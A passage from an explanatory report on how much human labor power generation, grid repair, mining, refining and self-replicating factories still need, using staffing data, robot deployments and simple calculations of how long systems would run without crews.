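| Gas plant with steam recovery | 20 to 40 permanent staff | Several weeks every few years, with shorter inspections in between |
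| Hydroelectric station | Often none on site; traveling crews | Days to weeks a year for each unit |
| Offshore wind farm | Roughly 90 technicians per gigawatt | A few days a year for each turbine |
| Solar farm | Often none on site; traveling crews | Short, and often at night |

### Hydroelectric stations

Hydroelectric stations have run unattended for longer than most other plants. Their turbines turn slowly, and water flows to them without anyone handling fuel. Dag Smedbold of the Norwegian power company Statkraft told the equipment maker ABB that two large stations due for new control systems "operate unmanned". Electricity Forum's *ABB solution will monitor, manage dozens of hydro plants* describes an older project to control 134 of Brookfield's North American facilities from a few national and regional centers.

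Remote operation has spread unevenly. Russia opened its first remote control center for a group of hydroelectric stations only in May 2026, according to www1.ru (2026). Operators there start, stop and adjust the generating units at three stations with a combined capacity of 55.4 megawatts, about a twentieth of the capacity of a large nuclear reactor.

Some of the work that keeps a power station running happens outside it. On the Niagara River, Ontario Power Generation uses an 85-tonne icebreaker for 300 to 400 hours each winter to stop ice from restricting the flow, Power Technology reports. Generating units also wear out. Hydro-Québec's *Potential La Grande capacity upgrades* gives a preliminary schedule for three large stations in northern Quebec, under which crews would replace one unit per station every year from 2030 to 2041.

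### A year at an offshore wind farm

Offshore wind has unusually good records of how often people visit the turbines. *Performance & Reliability Report 2025* (Yardley, Isaacs and Suryawanshi, 2026) covers 31 wind farms in British waters, with 1,947 turbines and over 7.5 gigawatts of capacity. In the year to March 2025, technicians boarded each turbine 67 times on average. This counts every technician separately, so a team of three makes three boardings.

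That comes to about 17,500 boardings a year per gigawatt. If each technician boards one turbine a day on 200 days a year, a gigawatt needs nearly 90 technicians, plus boat crews. For roughly the first five years of a turbine's operation, its manufacturer usually employs the technicians and looks after the spare parts, according to Invest Northumberland's *Offshore Wind Strategic Spares Hypothesis Testing Report*.

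For a farm of 100 average turbines, the table lists the main events in a year that may need a person. The numbers of outages and major repairs come from Yardley and colleagues' data, and the other numbers are assumptions.

| Event | Times a year | What could handle it now |
|---|---|---|
| A fault or alarm stops a turbine | 6,345 | Software or a remote operator in many cases; technicians in the rest |
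| Routine service of a turbine | 100 (assumed) | Technicians |
| Inspection of a turbine's blades | 100 (assumed) | Drones |
| Repair of a worn blade edge | 10 (assumed) | A robot on ropes, with a crew to rig and supervise it |
| Inspection of foundations and cables | 20 (assumed) | Underwater robots, with pilots on a ship |
| Major repair, such as a new gearbox or blade | 6 to 10 | A crew with a jack-up ship, which stands on the seabed to lift heavy parts |

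Most of the outages can't have needed a visit of their own. The farm's 6,743 boardings amount to about 2,250 visits by teams of three, or six a day. Even if every visit dealt with a different outage, about 65% of the outages would have ended without a visit. Outages per turbine also rose from 26 to 63 in two years while boardings hardly changed, so many of the additional outages were probably brief or reflected a change in reporting.

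Robots have made the most progress on turbine blades. Drones photograph them for cracks and worn edges, and companies such as Aerones and Rope Robotics make machines that hang beside a blade and can sand, fill and coat it. This spares technicians some dangerous work on ropes but saves few trips. If two technicians would otherwise board each turbine once a year to inspect its blades, drones avoid 200 boardings, or 3% of the total.

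Most of the remaining work is inside the turbine. Yardley and colleagues find that the equipment that delivers the generator's power to the grid causes the most outages. The yaw system, which turns the turbine into the wind, is another frequent cause. A technician may have to identify and replace a failed motor or circuit board in a cramped compartment high above the sea. This work resembles the repairs that are hardest for robots, and the turbine was not designed for robots to work on.

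Major repairs are rare but slow. The repaired components are out of service for an average of 1,000 hours, partly because suitable ships are scarce and the weather often prevents lifting. The owner may also wait until several parts need replacing. The average repair campaign covers 5.4 parts and lasts about two months.

How long the farm would keep running without visits depends on how many faults need a person to fix them. If each turbine has two such faults a year, at random times, 37% of the turbines would still be running after six months and 14% after a year. If each has seven, which is about a third of the number of visits a turbine now gets in a year, only 3% would be running after six months. A broken cable could stop a large part of the farm much sooner.

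### Solar farms and gas plants

A solar farm has thousands of panels and, often, hundreds of inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. One failed inverter may reduce production by less than 1%, so the repair can wait. In deserts, robots brush dust off the panels at night, without water. Maximo, a robot from the American power company AES, lifts panels into place during construction. People still do much of the remaining work, including laying cables and preparing the ground.

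Some of the blades in a gas turbine work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Air flowing through tiny channels inside them keeps them from melting, but their coatings still wear and cracks develop. Many turbines need an inspection of the hot parts after roughly 25,000 hours, or about three years of continuous running, and a complete overhaul after about 50,000.

To overhaul a turbine, the crew first lets it cool while a motor slowly turns the shaft, because a hot shaft can bend if it stops turning. Technicians disconnect the pipes and sensors, unbolt the casing and lift off its upper half with a crane. They remove the burners and then the blades, which go to a workshop for new coatings or to the scrapyard. The crew fits the replacements in an order that keeps the shaft balanced, checks gaps as small as a fraction of a millimeter, closes the casing and tests the machine. This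 can take dozens of people several weeks.

The manufacturer or a specialist contractor supplies much of this labor under a long-term service agreement, so the plant depends on more people than its own staff of 20 to 40. Small cameras and crawling robots can inspect parts of a turbine or generator without opening it, which helps the owner decide when to schedule an overhaul, but people still do the overhaul.

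### Fuel as a hidden labor input

Unlike wind and solar farms, a coal plant needs constant fuel deliveries. A one-gigawatt plant at full power burns about 9,000 tonnes of coal a day, roughly one long trainload, and a typical stockpile lasts for weeks. Even with a fully automated control room, the plant still depends on miners, train crews and the people who clear jammed conveyors.

Gas power plants usually have little or no fuel on site. They rely on pipeline pressure, which depends on compressors, processing plants and wells. Some of those wells are on offshore platforms with nobody aboard. *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (Nielsen, 2016), a report for Norway's petroleum directorate, counted more than 1,000 such platforms in the American part of the Gulf of Mexico alone.

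| Type of unmanned platform | Time between visits | Hours of work on board per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, with processing equipment and a helideck | A day to a week | No figure |
| Simple, with a helideck | 2 to 4 weeks | 5,000 to 6,000 |
| Simple, reached by boat | 3 to 5 weeks | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| Minimal, with no crane or processing | 6 to 24 months, in theory | Under 500, in theory |
| Very small, with one or two wells | Half a week to 2 weeks | No figure |

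The hours exclude work on the wells. The simple platforms reached by boat and the minimal platforms were available 95% to 99.5% of the time, which shows that having less equipment and fewer visits does not necessarily reduce production.

Much of the equipment on an ordinary platform is there for its crew. Fire pumps, lifeboats and helidecks need inspections, which bring more people aboard, who need more safety equipment. The minimal platforms avoid this by leaving out most of that equipment. Visitors bring their own life rafts and fire extinguishers, and they replace whole modules instead of repairing them on site. The smallest platforms have even less equipment but get frequent visits, because they tend to be close to shore and easy to reach by boat. A site can therefore get more visits than it needs.

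Newer platforms take this design further. The Norwegian oil company Aker BP has designed its unmanned Munin platform without a helideck, living quarters or lifeboats. Crews will come only for planned campaigns, on a ship whose gangway stays connected while anyone is on the platform. Another Norwegian company, Equinor, planned one or two maintenance campaigns a year for its Oseberg H platform, according to AOG Digital's *Unmanned Platform Starts Production at Oseberg Vestflanken 2*.

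People on land still supervise these platforms. Munin is part of a development called Yggdrasil, which Aker BP will monitor and control from a central room onshore. Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), audited this arrangement in May 2026 and called it a significant change from the traditional one, in which most of this work takes place offshore.

Robots have begun to take over some inspections between visits, though neither of the two described here does repairs. Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* (2026) reports that Aker BP is testing one on Fenris, an unmanned platform that will start production in 2027. The company wants to know how well the robot withstands the weather and how reliably it communicates. JPT's *Aker Solutions Drone Sails Past Milestone* reports that a pilot onshore in Stavanger has flown an inspection drone on another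 of the company's platforms.

### Nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor needs refueling only every 18 to 24 months, but it needs far more people than any other kind of power plant. A large American reactor employs 500 to 800 people, including mechanics, chemists, radiation specialists, guards and operators who work in shifts around the clock. Around a thousand contractors may join them for a refueling outage, when workers open the reactor, replace roughly a third of the fuel and do the inspections and repairs that are impossible while it is running.

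Regulation accounts for some of this staffing, and the American rules are changing. A new set, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society. Companies can choose it instead of the older rules, which regulators developed for large water-cooled reactors. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part 53*, the new rules allow smaller staffs and some operation from remote facilities. They also let a plant change its output automatically in response to outside signals.

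Part 53 relaxes operator licensing most for plants that can handle accidents without any human action. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, operators at these plants can work under a general license instead of each needing an individual one. This makes them easier to hire and replace, but the plants still have operators.

A second set of rules, Part 57, is meant for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The proposal, which the Federal Register (2026) published on May 1, distinguishes three arrangements:

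- **Remote monitoring** means observing the plant's data from outside the site.
- **Remote operation** means commanding the reactor from outside.
- **Autonomous operation** means that the plant performs its operational and safety functions without human intervention, external commands or active control input, even in an accident.

To qualify, a developer would have to show that even a severe accident would expose a member of the public to no more than 10 millisieverts. A worker inside the JET fusion machine would have received twice that dose in five hours. The reactor would also have to stay under a fuel limit. The commission does not expect to station a full-time inspector at these plants, and according to Power Magazine, one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

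Part 57 appears to have still been a proposal in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the presidential order that also shaped Part 57. There is also little experience to base the rules on. No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the proposal came out, according to SEJ's *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*.

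Microreactors may not need fewer people than large reactors for the same amount of power. SEJ defines them as producing 20 megawatts or less and notes that a standard large reactor produces 60 times as much. Sixty microreactors replacing a large reactor with 500 to 800 staff would use fewer people only if each needed fewer than about 8 to 13, including guards, mechanics and remote operators. A fleet could probably achieve this by sharing staff, but a single microreactor with its own guards on every shift might not.

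### The grid

Power lines have had automatic protection for much longer than factories have had robots. When a branch touches a line, the current surges. A relay detects this and opens a circuit breaker, usually within a fraction of a second. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, so the breaker closes again after a pause. If the fault is still there, the breaker reopens and may repeat the cycle once or twice before staying open.

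On newer networks, software then uses sensors to locate the damaged section, opens the switches on both sides of it and supplies the other customers through a different line. This may take only a minute or so. Customers on the damaged section have to wait for a crew.

People still make some of the decisions that affect the whole grid. Hydro-Québec's *Power Transmission* reports that automatic controls handle most of the delivery of electricity, but the company's control center still constantly needs people to make important decisions about control and security.

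Substations, which change the voltage and connect lines, can run for long periods without anyone there. Hunan Daily (2026) reports that in the Chinese province of Hunan, staff in a central station watch the 500-kilovolt substations through cameras, sensors and inspection robots, and operate switches remotely. Drones patrol all the province's lines of 35 kilovolts and above on preset routes, more than five times as efficiently as manual inspection. The grid company still does about 90,000 jobs a year on live distribution lines.

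Live-line work means repairing or connecting a power line without switching it off, so customers keep their power. The danger makes it an obvious job for robots. In January 2026, a robot controlled remotely by an operator stripped insulation from a 10-kilovolt line and fitted a grounding ring in the city of Tianshui, according to China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026). CRI's *State Grid Gannan Power Supply Company* (2026) describes a similar job in April 2026 at an altitude of about 3,000 meters.

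Each was the local company's first use of such a robot. Some companies elsewhere in China have more experience, but the robots are far from being routine everywhere if a single job still makes the news.

That may change quickly. Li (2026), in *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, reports that State Grid, the country's largest grid company, plans to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan. That is about $1 billion, the figure Yang (2026) gives in *China plans to invest billions on a robot army*. Li mistakenly gives $9.4 billion.

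| Robots in the plan | Number | Average price | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 300,000 yuan | Inspection |
| Two-armed | 3,000 | 600,000 yuan | Handling equipment and responding to faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 5 million yuan | Live-line work |

Nearly 60% of the robots would do inspections. China has roughly 100,000 substations, so the 5,000 robot dogs would cover about 5% of them at one per substation. The robot figures come from people familiar with a purchase plan, so they don't show how many robots State Grid has received or how much work the robots do without an operator.

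Repairing storm damage is much harder to automate than inspecting substations. The damage is scattered over a wide area, often behind blocked roads, and customers need their power back quickly. A crew has to find each break, clear the trees, make sure the line is dead, replace the poles and pull up new wire. A fallen tree may be holding a pole under tension, so cutting the tree in the wrong place can injure someone. Drones can help find the damage, but people do most of the rest with trucks, cranes and saws.

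Storms also create short, extreme peaks in demand for labor. Suppose a hurricane breaks 5,000 poles, and a crew of five can replace four a day. Replacing them all in five days takes 250 crews, or 1,250 people, whom the utility may not need again for years. American utilities handle these peaks by lending each other crews. They could share robots too, but the robots would have to be easy to transport and able to work on unfamiliar equipment, in mud and wind, without a reliable data connection.

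### If the crews stopped coming

Suppose everyone in the power sector, including control room staff, stopped working, and automatic systems kept running for as long as they could. The times in the table are rough judgments for individual plants.

| Source | Likely first cause of failure | Time until most output is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Jammed fuel or ash equipment, then an empty stockpile | Days |
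| Gas | Falling pipeline pressure, or a shutdown that nobody resets | Days to weeks |
| Large nuclear reactor | An automatic shutdown that nobody reverses | Days to months |
| Offshore wind | Faults in one turbine after another | Months |
| Hydro with a large reservoir | Faults in the units, blocked intakes | Months to a year or more |
| Solar with batteries | Failed inverters and batteries | Years |

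Reactors would also be dangerous to abandon. Their fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and most existing plants need pumps to remove it. If the grid failed, the pumps would depend on diesel generators, which typically have about a week's fuel.

On a large shared grid, the plants that stopped first would probably bring down the others, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. As coal and gas plants dropped out, automatic systems would disconnect customers to restore the balance. If they didn't act fast enough, the whole grid would lose power. Most solar inverters and wind turbines would then shut down, because they need a working grid to synchronize with. Many hydroelectric stations can start without outside power, but somebody normally has to coordinate the restart.

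The most durable arrangement would therefore be a small, separate system combining a hydroelectric station close to its customers with solar panels, batteries and inverters that can run without an outside grid. A short or buried line would avoid most storm damage. If the station had ten units that failed independently, each running for six months on average before it needed a person, half would have stopped after about four months, and the last would stop after about a year and a half on average. Debris blocking a shared intake, however, could stop all ten in a day.

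The solar panels would last longer. If each of 1,000 inverters fails once in ten years on average, 90% would still work after one year and 61% after five. Dust and plants would reduce the output further, especially in places with little rain or fast-growing trees. A fault in a shared transformer could disconnect the whole site. Panels can last for decades, but batteries and inverters usually wear out sooner. With spare parts and a robot to install them, the system might run for decades, until the spares ran out.

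## Mining and refining materials

The metal in spare parts comes from rock. To extract it, a mining company surveys the ground, drills holes, fills them with explosives and blasts. It then loads the broken ore, hauls it away, crushes it and refines it. Machines with nobody on board now routinely do some of these steps.

| Step | What machines do with nobody on board | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
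| Survey | Drones map pits and stockpiles | Take and interpret rock samples |
| Drilling | Rigs drill a planned pattern of holes | Set boundaries, change worn drill bits |
| Charging and blasting | Very little outside trials | Fill the holes, place detonators, clear the area |
| Loading | Some underground loaders dig by themselves | Drive most excavators |
| Hauling | Trucks drive between excavators and dumps | Plan routes, recover stopped trucks, repair them |
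| Rail | Trains run from mine to port in one region of Australia | Set routes, repair trains and track |
| Crushing | Crushers and conveyors run under remote control | Clear blockages, replace worn linings |
| Refining | Software controls temperatures and flows | Take samples, fix leaks, rebuild equipment during shutdowns |

### How a haul truck drives itself

People first draw the mine's roads, loading areas and dumps on a digital map. A central program assigns each truck to an excavator and a dump, and shows the stretch of road the truck is about to use, which miners call its permission line. The truck follows the route by satellite positioning and reports to the control room over a wireless network. Lasers and radar at both ends of the truck scan for obstacles. If a rock falls off one truck, the next should detect it and stop, according to BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless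 trucks*, a report from Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi iron ore mine in Western Australia. The reporter also saw a couple of trucks stop because the road was rough.

Driverless trucks are much easier to run in a closed mine than on a public road. Every vehicle that enters the trucks' zone carries a precise GPS unit, and a controller confirms by radio that it is visible in the system. Software then surrounds the vehicle with a virtual bubble that makes the trucks slow down or stop. A city could not require every cyclist and child to follow the same procedure. The mine also builds its roads for the trucks and can close one when needed. If a truck's software can't determine what to do, the truck can stop and the mine loses some production, whereas a car that stops on a highway creates a new danger.

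People driving other vehicles and wet roads still cause incidents with autonomous mining trucks. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 incidents involving these trucks in Western Australia between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, someone drove another vehicle into a truck's path, and seven of these ended in a collision. In ten others, a truck lost traction on a wet road.

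Someone in the pit has to report how wet the road is, because a controller far away can't see it and water lengthens a truck's braking distance. That distance is v²/2a, where v is the truck's speed and a is its deceleration. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), a truck that decelerates at 3 m/s² stops in about 21 meters. If water halves its grip, it needs about 41 meters.

Even a safe stop can create dangerous work. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes an incident that began when a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Two trucks stopped, and two workers went to drive them away manually. The trucks were still connected and were only waiting for nearby vehicles that had lost contact. When staff switched off the last of those vehicles in the system, the bubble around it disappeared and both trucks drove off. One worker was already climbing into a cab and took control,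 and the other got out of the way.

### The world's fleet

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including autonomous-ready trucks that may still have drivers. China had 3,843 of them, or 68%. Mining Technology's *China global leader autonomous surface mining trucks* gives China 562 two years earlier and Australia 1,024 in July 2025. Growth has exceeded at least one forecast, cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, of just over 1,800 trucks worldwide by the end of 2025, though that forecast may have used a narrower definition.

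Tonly (China) has the most trucks in GlobalData's count, followed by LGMG (China), Komatsu (Japan) and Caterpillar (US). Skillings, a mining trade publication, reports that Komatsu has commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck. The Chinese company EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 trucks, but it mainly supplies the driving technology, so its total probably overlaps with the truck makers' totals.

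Counting trucks exaggerates China's lead, because many Chinese trucks are small. Komatsu's 1,000th truck carries 290 tonnes, according to Pitts, while trucks at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia carry 90 tonnes. China has 68% of the trucks, but if each of them carried 90 tonnes and each truck elsewhere carried 290, it would have only 39% of the carrying capacity.

China is well ahead in electric trucks. In May 2025, Yimin launched 100 battery-electric trucks that have no cab and can work at −40°C. World Coal's *World's first fleet of 100 5G-A autonomous electric mining trucks* puts their efficiency at 120% of a human-driven truck's, a figure that apparently comes from the companies involved. Tonly has since signed an agreement covering 800 autonomous electric trucks in Xinjiang, Skillings reports. In the Pilbara, the iron ore region that includes Greater Nammuldi, BHP, Rio Tinto and Caterpillar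 were testing only two battery-electric trucks in June 2026, according to Caterpillar (2026).

### Rio Tinto's trucks and trains

Rio Tinto began testing autonomous trucks in the Pilbara in 2008, so its record of running large machines without drivers is one of the longest. When the BBC visited, more than 360 of the company's trucks there, about 84%, were autonomous, as were nearly 40 drills. Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away, oversee 17 mines.

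The driverless trucks gain most of their advantage by working through breaks and shift changes. Rio Tinto (2018) estimated that in 2017 each one ran about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, and that loading and hauling cost around 15% less per unit. Matthew Holcz, who manages the company's Pilbara mines, told the BBC that automation had raised productivity by about 15%.

Other owners have had less success. Whitehaven Coal's chief executive, Paul Flynn, told investors in *H1 FY26 Financial Results* (2026) that the autonomous trucks at the company's recently acquired Queensland operations were less productive than it had assumed when it bought them.

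Autonomous trucks have a good safety record. Rio Tinto attributed no injuries to its autonomous trucks in their first decade. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the company introduced autonomous trucks. Other changes at the mine may have contributed, but a drop that large is hard to explain without the trucks.

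The ore then travels to the coast on trains without drivers. Rio Tinto's *World first autonomous trains deployed* describes about 200 locomotives on more than 1,700 kilometers of track. An average round trip covers 800 kilometers and takes 40 hours, including loading and unloading. Staff in Perth set the route, and computers on the train and in the control center handle everything else, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. The railway is less isolated than a mine because it has 42 public level crossings, which Rio Tinto monitors with cameras.

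One of these trains crashed into stationary wagons in May 2024. MQ World reports that the collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives, and quotes a company spokesperson saying nobody was nearby. But a union coordinator told the BBC that workers had been repairing the front of the broken-down train and had to evacuate before the impact. If these accounts describe the same crash, both could be roughly right, since the trains are 2.4 kilometers long and the workers may have been at the far end.

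Rio Tinto says no one has lost a job because of automation. Some drivers became controllers in Perth, while others learned to operate excavators and bulldozers or moved to mines that still need drivers. This doesn't show how many drivers the company would have hired without automation, and the union expects job losses once there are fewer places to move people to.

The remaining jobs can be demanding. One controller typically oversees 25 trucks, while a "builder" plans their routes. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite research in which controllers sometimes went six hours without a break because nobody could relieve them.

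### How many people a million tonnes takes

The Greater Nammuldi mine has about 50 autonomous trucks and around 400 workers on site at any time. AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA* reports that Rio Tinto's autonomous fleet had moved 4.8 billion tonnes in 8.9 million operating hours. That is an average of about 539 tonnes per truck per operating hour, or just under two full loads.

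If three-quarters of the 50 trucks are running at any moment, they move a million tonnes of ore and waste in about 49 hours. The example also assumes that half of the 400 workers are on shift at a time, and that a conventional mine would need the same workers plus a driver for every running truck.

| Hours of work per million tonnes moved | Conventional mine | Automated mine |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 1,850 | 0 |
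| Controllers and route builders | 0 | 200 |
| Everyone else on shift | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Total | 11,750 | 10,100 |

Automation removes nearly 90% of the work of driving trucks but only about 14% of all the work at the mine, because most people there do other jobs. The saving could be somewhat larger, since a conventional mine also needs dispatchers, relief drivers, and cooks and cleaners for all of them.

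By the removal test, such a mine would lose all its long-run output. Excavators still have operators, so the trucks would run out of ore to haul within minutes. Trains could keep hauling stockpiled ore for a while. Rio Tinto is following work by Komatsu and Caterpillar on excavators, loaders and bulldozers without operators on board. These could keep the trucks supplied until the machines ran out of blasted rock or fuel.

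### What happened at Syama

The Australian company Resolute Mining planned to use human drivers in its underground gold mine at Syama, in Mali. In 2018, after work on the access tunnels had begun, it redesigned the mine around automated loading and hauling. The mine uses sub-level caving, in which crews blast ore from a stack of tunnels and loaders collect it as it falls. This method suits automation because the loaders repeatedly drive the same short routes.

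In *Syama All-In Sustaining Cost reduced to US$746 per ounce* (2018), Resolute Mining promised 2.4 million tonnes of ore a year from automated loaders and trucks and partly automated drills. The US$746 includes the spending needed to keep the mine going and was down from $881 in the original plan. John Welborn, then the chief executive, told Freight News that ore would reach the surface "without ever being manually handled".

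Much of the equipment worked by early 2020. Trucks were driving themselves underground and on the surface, and automated drilling had increased the distance drilled by 21%, according to Mining Magazine's *Syama's automation surge*. Loading was the hardest part to automate. The automatic digging system was about 70% effective, up from 40% at first. If that means it filled 70% of buckets without help, and each loader digs once every five minutes, a remote operator would have had to help each loader about every 17 minutes.

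Production eventually came close to the plan, but costs did not. Resolute Mining's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) puts the operation's output at 2.3 million tonnes of ore and its cost at $1,410 per ounce of gold. *Gold miner showing signs of growth* (Jardim, 2023) reports that the underground mine made a small profit, its first, in the second half of 2022.

Automation can explain only a small part of the extra cost. The plan was for mining costs to fall by $5.30 per tonne of ore, and each ounce of gold takes about 13 tonnes, so automation was supposed to save at most about $70 an ounce. Without that saving, the planned cost would have been about $815 an ounce. The processing plant had a larger effect because it recovered 78% of the gold instead of the planned 89%. Fuel and materials had also become more expensive.

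The mine still depends on people and deliveries. Resolute Mining's *2021 Annual Report* lists 4,059 employees and contractors across the company, which had one other producing mine. In spring 2026, fighting in Mali disrupted the supply of explosives, and underground blasting became unreliable. The *Syama Operational Update* (2026) forecasts about 30,000 ounces for the second quarter instead of 40,000 to 45,000, mostly because equipment for an open pit at the site arrived late. The company was looking for more operators for the underground mine.

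Older underground mines are automating more gradually. According to a presentation at AusIMM (2025), an Australian mining institute, the Granny Smith gold mine in Western Australia had six autonomous trucks and used them at shift change, when a tunnel would otherwise be idle.

### Tires, explosives and shutdowns

Most of the jobs people still do at an automated mine involve heavy, awkward objects or places that keep changing. Robots have begun to help with several of these jobs.

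- **Tires.** The largest trucks have tires about four meters high that weigh around five tonnes. A machine grips the tire, but technicians guide it and undo the nuts.
- **Explosives.** A crew usually places a detonator and pumps explosive into each hole, which may have crumbled or filled with water since the rig drilled it. ABB and the Swedish mining company Boliden have tested a robot that finds the holes with a camera and fills them. Resolute worked on introducing wireless detonators at Syama, which remove the job of connecting wires.
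- **Ground support.** Miners bolt steel mesh to the roofs of tunnels to hold loose rock. Rigs drill and insert many of the bolts, usually with an operator in a protected cab.
- **Cables, pipes and pumps.** Crews have to move these whenever the pit gets deeper or the excavators change position.
- **Spills.** Rock falls from trucks and conveyors. A remotely operated bulldozer can clear a road, but someone often has to shovel out the space under a conveyor.
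- **Breakdowns.** Mechanics repair trucks in a workshop or wherever they stop.

Some mining bulldozers are only partly automated. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a system in which one operator remotely supervises up to four bulldozers. Use of the bulldozers rose by 25%, but the operator still has to steer the first pass over each strip of ground. The machine then repeats that pass up to 12 times before the operator has to reconnect.

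Plant shutdowns need the most people at once. Rock wears away the steel lining of a grinding mill, and crews have to stop the mill to replace the lining's heavy plates. Manufacturers have developed robots that can remove the bolts and place the new plates, but a shutdown includes hundreds of other jobs. In 2022 Resolute closed part of the Syama plant for 36 days, mainly to rebuild the heat-resistant lining of its roaster, a furnace that prepares the ore so that chemicals can reach the gold. The next major shutdown, in 2026, was due to last four weeks.

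### Materials for chips and robots

Chips and robots also need materials that few places produce. The shares in the table are approximate and describe the mid-2020s.

| Material | Use | Where it comes from | Work that is still manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | Mostly one town in North Carolina | Mining, inspection, plant maintenance |
| Copper | Wiring, motors | Chile mines about a quarter; China refines nearly half | Finding faults in refining tanks, furnace repairs |
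| Rare earths | Magnets in motors | China mines about 70% and refines about 90% | Sampling, cleaning tanks, handling powders |
| Neon and helium | Lasers and cooling in fabs | A few countries, including Qatar and the US for helium | Connecting and testing containers |
| Photoresist | Patterning wafers | Mostly Japanese companies | Quality control, changing containers |

Quartz has the most concentrated supply of these. Chipmakers need large single crystals of silicon, which other companies pull from molten silicon in a quartz crucible. Impurities in the quartz would get into the silicon, and each crucible lasts for only one or a few crystals, so production depends on a steady supply of very pure quartz. The purest natural quartz comes mostly from two companies in Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped production at both in September 2024. They restarted within weeks, but only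 after crews had repaired the damage.

Copper needs far more digging. At a typical grade of 0.6% and with 85% recovery, a tonne of copper takes about 196 tonnes of ore. If the mine also removes two tonnes of waste for every tonne of ore, its trucks move nearly 590 tonnes. At the automated mine in the example above, that would take about six hours of human work, excluding refining. In the final stage of refining, an electric current moves copper from impure plates to pure ones hanging in tanks of acid. Cranes and stripping machines handle the plates, but the growing metal can touch a neighboring plate and cause a short circuit, which a worker often has to find and clear.

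Rare earths are difficult to separate because neighboring elements behave almost identically. A refinery mixes the dissolved metals with an oily liquid that absorbs one slightly more readily than the other, and repeats this in tank after tank. If each stage improves the ratio of two metals by a factor of 1.5, going from an equal mixture to 10,000 to 1 takes

ln(10,000) / ln(1.5) ≈ 23 stages

under ideal conditions. With a dozen or more elements to separate and imperfect mixing, a real plant can have hundreds of tanks. Pumps and control software can run them continuously, but people still take samples and remove the sludge that collects between the liquids.

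Liquids and gases are generally easier to handle without people than solids, because they flow through pipes and don't have to be gripped or positioned. Many plants that separate air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon already run with nobody on site, supervised from a remote center. Gas cylinders still need people to inspect, connect, test for leaks and deliver them.

Concentrated supply makes the whole chain fragile, as the hurricane showed, but it also leaves fewer plants to automate. Two quartz producers could justify custom-built robots more easily than thousands of small copper workshops could. The automated plants would still need tires, pumps, acid and furnace linings from other industries, most of which also have manual jobs.

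## Building new machines, plants and robots

The industries that supply automated mines and refineries buy their own machines from other suppliers. Machines that cannot replace their own worn parts eventually stop. Closure is the share of a production system's parts, materials and energy that the system can make itself. A car plant has very little closure because it does not make its robots, steel or electricity. The world economy has complete closure because it has no outside supplier, but it needs people to achieve it.

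### Machines that copy themselves

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in principle how a machine could copy itself. The design has a constructor that can build any machine from a coded description, a copier that copies descriptions, and a controller. The controller gives the constructor a description of all three parts, and the constructor builds a second set. The copier then copies the description, and the controller puts the copy in the new machine, which can repeat the process. Because the machine copies the description separately, the description doesn't have to contain itself.

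Von Neumann imagined this machine surrounded by an unlimited supply of ready-made parts. A NASA summer study in 1980 took on the harder problem of making the parts too. Its chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposes an automated factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. Freitas (1981) describes a version that grows from a 100-ton "seed". Robots would dig up lunar soil, and the factory would extract the elements it needed, shape them into parts and assemble the parts into machines. If the first unit took a year to set up and the number of units then doubled every year, there would be 512 units after ten years.

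A closed system, one that can make all its own parts, must also replace them as fast as they wear out. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) defines the growth factor of such a system as the largest number ρ for which it can produce at least ρ times as much of every good as it takes in. The system expands if ρ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If 100 machines build eight new ones a year while ten wear out, ρ is 0.98. At that rate, half the machines are gone in about 34 years, even though the system can make every part.

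### The last few percent

The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of its own mass. The amount depends on how many chemical elements the factory's machines contain.

| Mix of materials | Elements | Soil per kilogram for complete closure |
|---|---|---|
| US industry in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| Average US use of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
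| The team's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |

*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) reports that all three mixes reach 90% closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, but the remaining 10% takes 10 to 1,000 times as much. It therefore suggests that stopping at 90–95% and importing the rest from Earth as "vitamins" might be cheaper. Vitamins are typically light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

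Suppose a system of machines weighs 1,000 tonnes and a tenth of it wears out each year. The system makes 95% of its own mass and takes the other 5% from a stock of 50 tonnes of imported parts. If the system doesn't grow, replacing worn parts uses 5 tonnes of imports a year, so the stock lasts ten years. Doubling the system's size would use all 50 tonnes even if nothing wore out, so with wear the stock runs out before the system doubles.

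| Share of its own mass the system makes | Years the stock lasts without growth | Largest size the stock allows, ignoring wear |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 1,500 tonnes |
| 95% | 10 | 2,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 50 | 6,000 tonnes |
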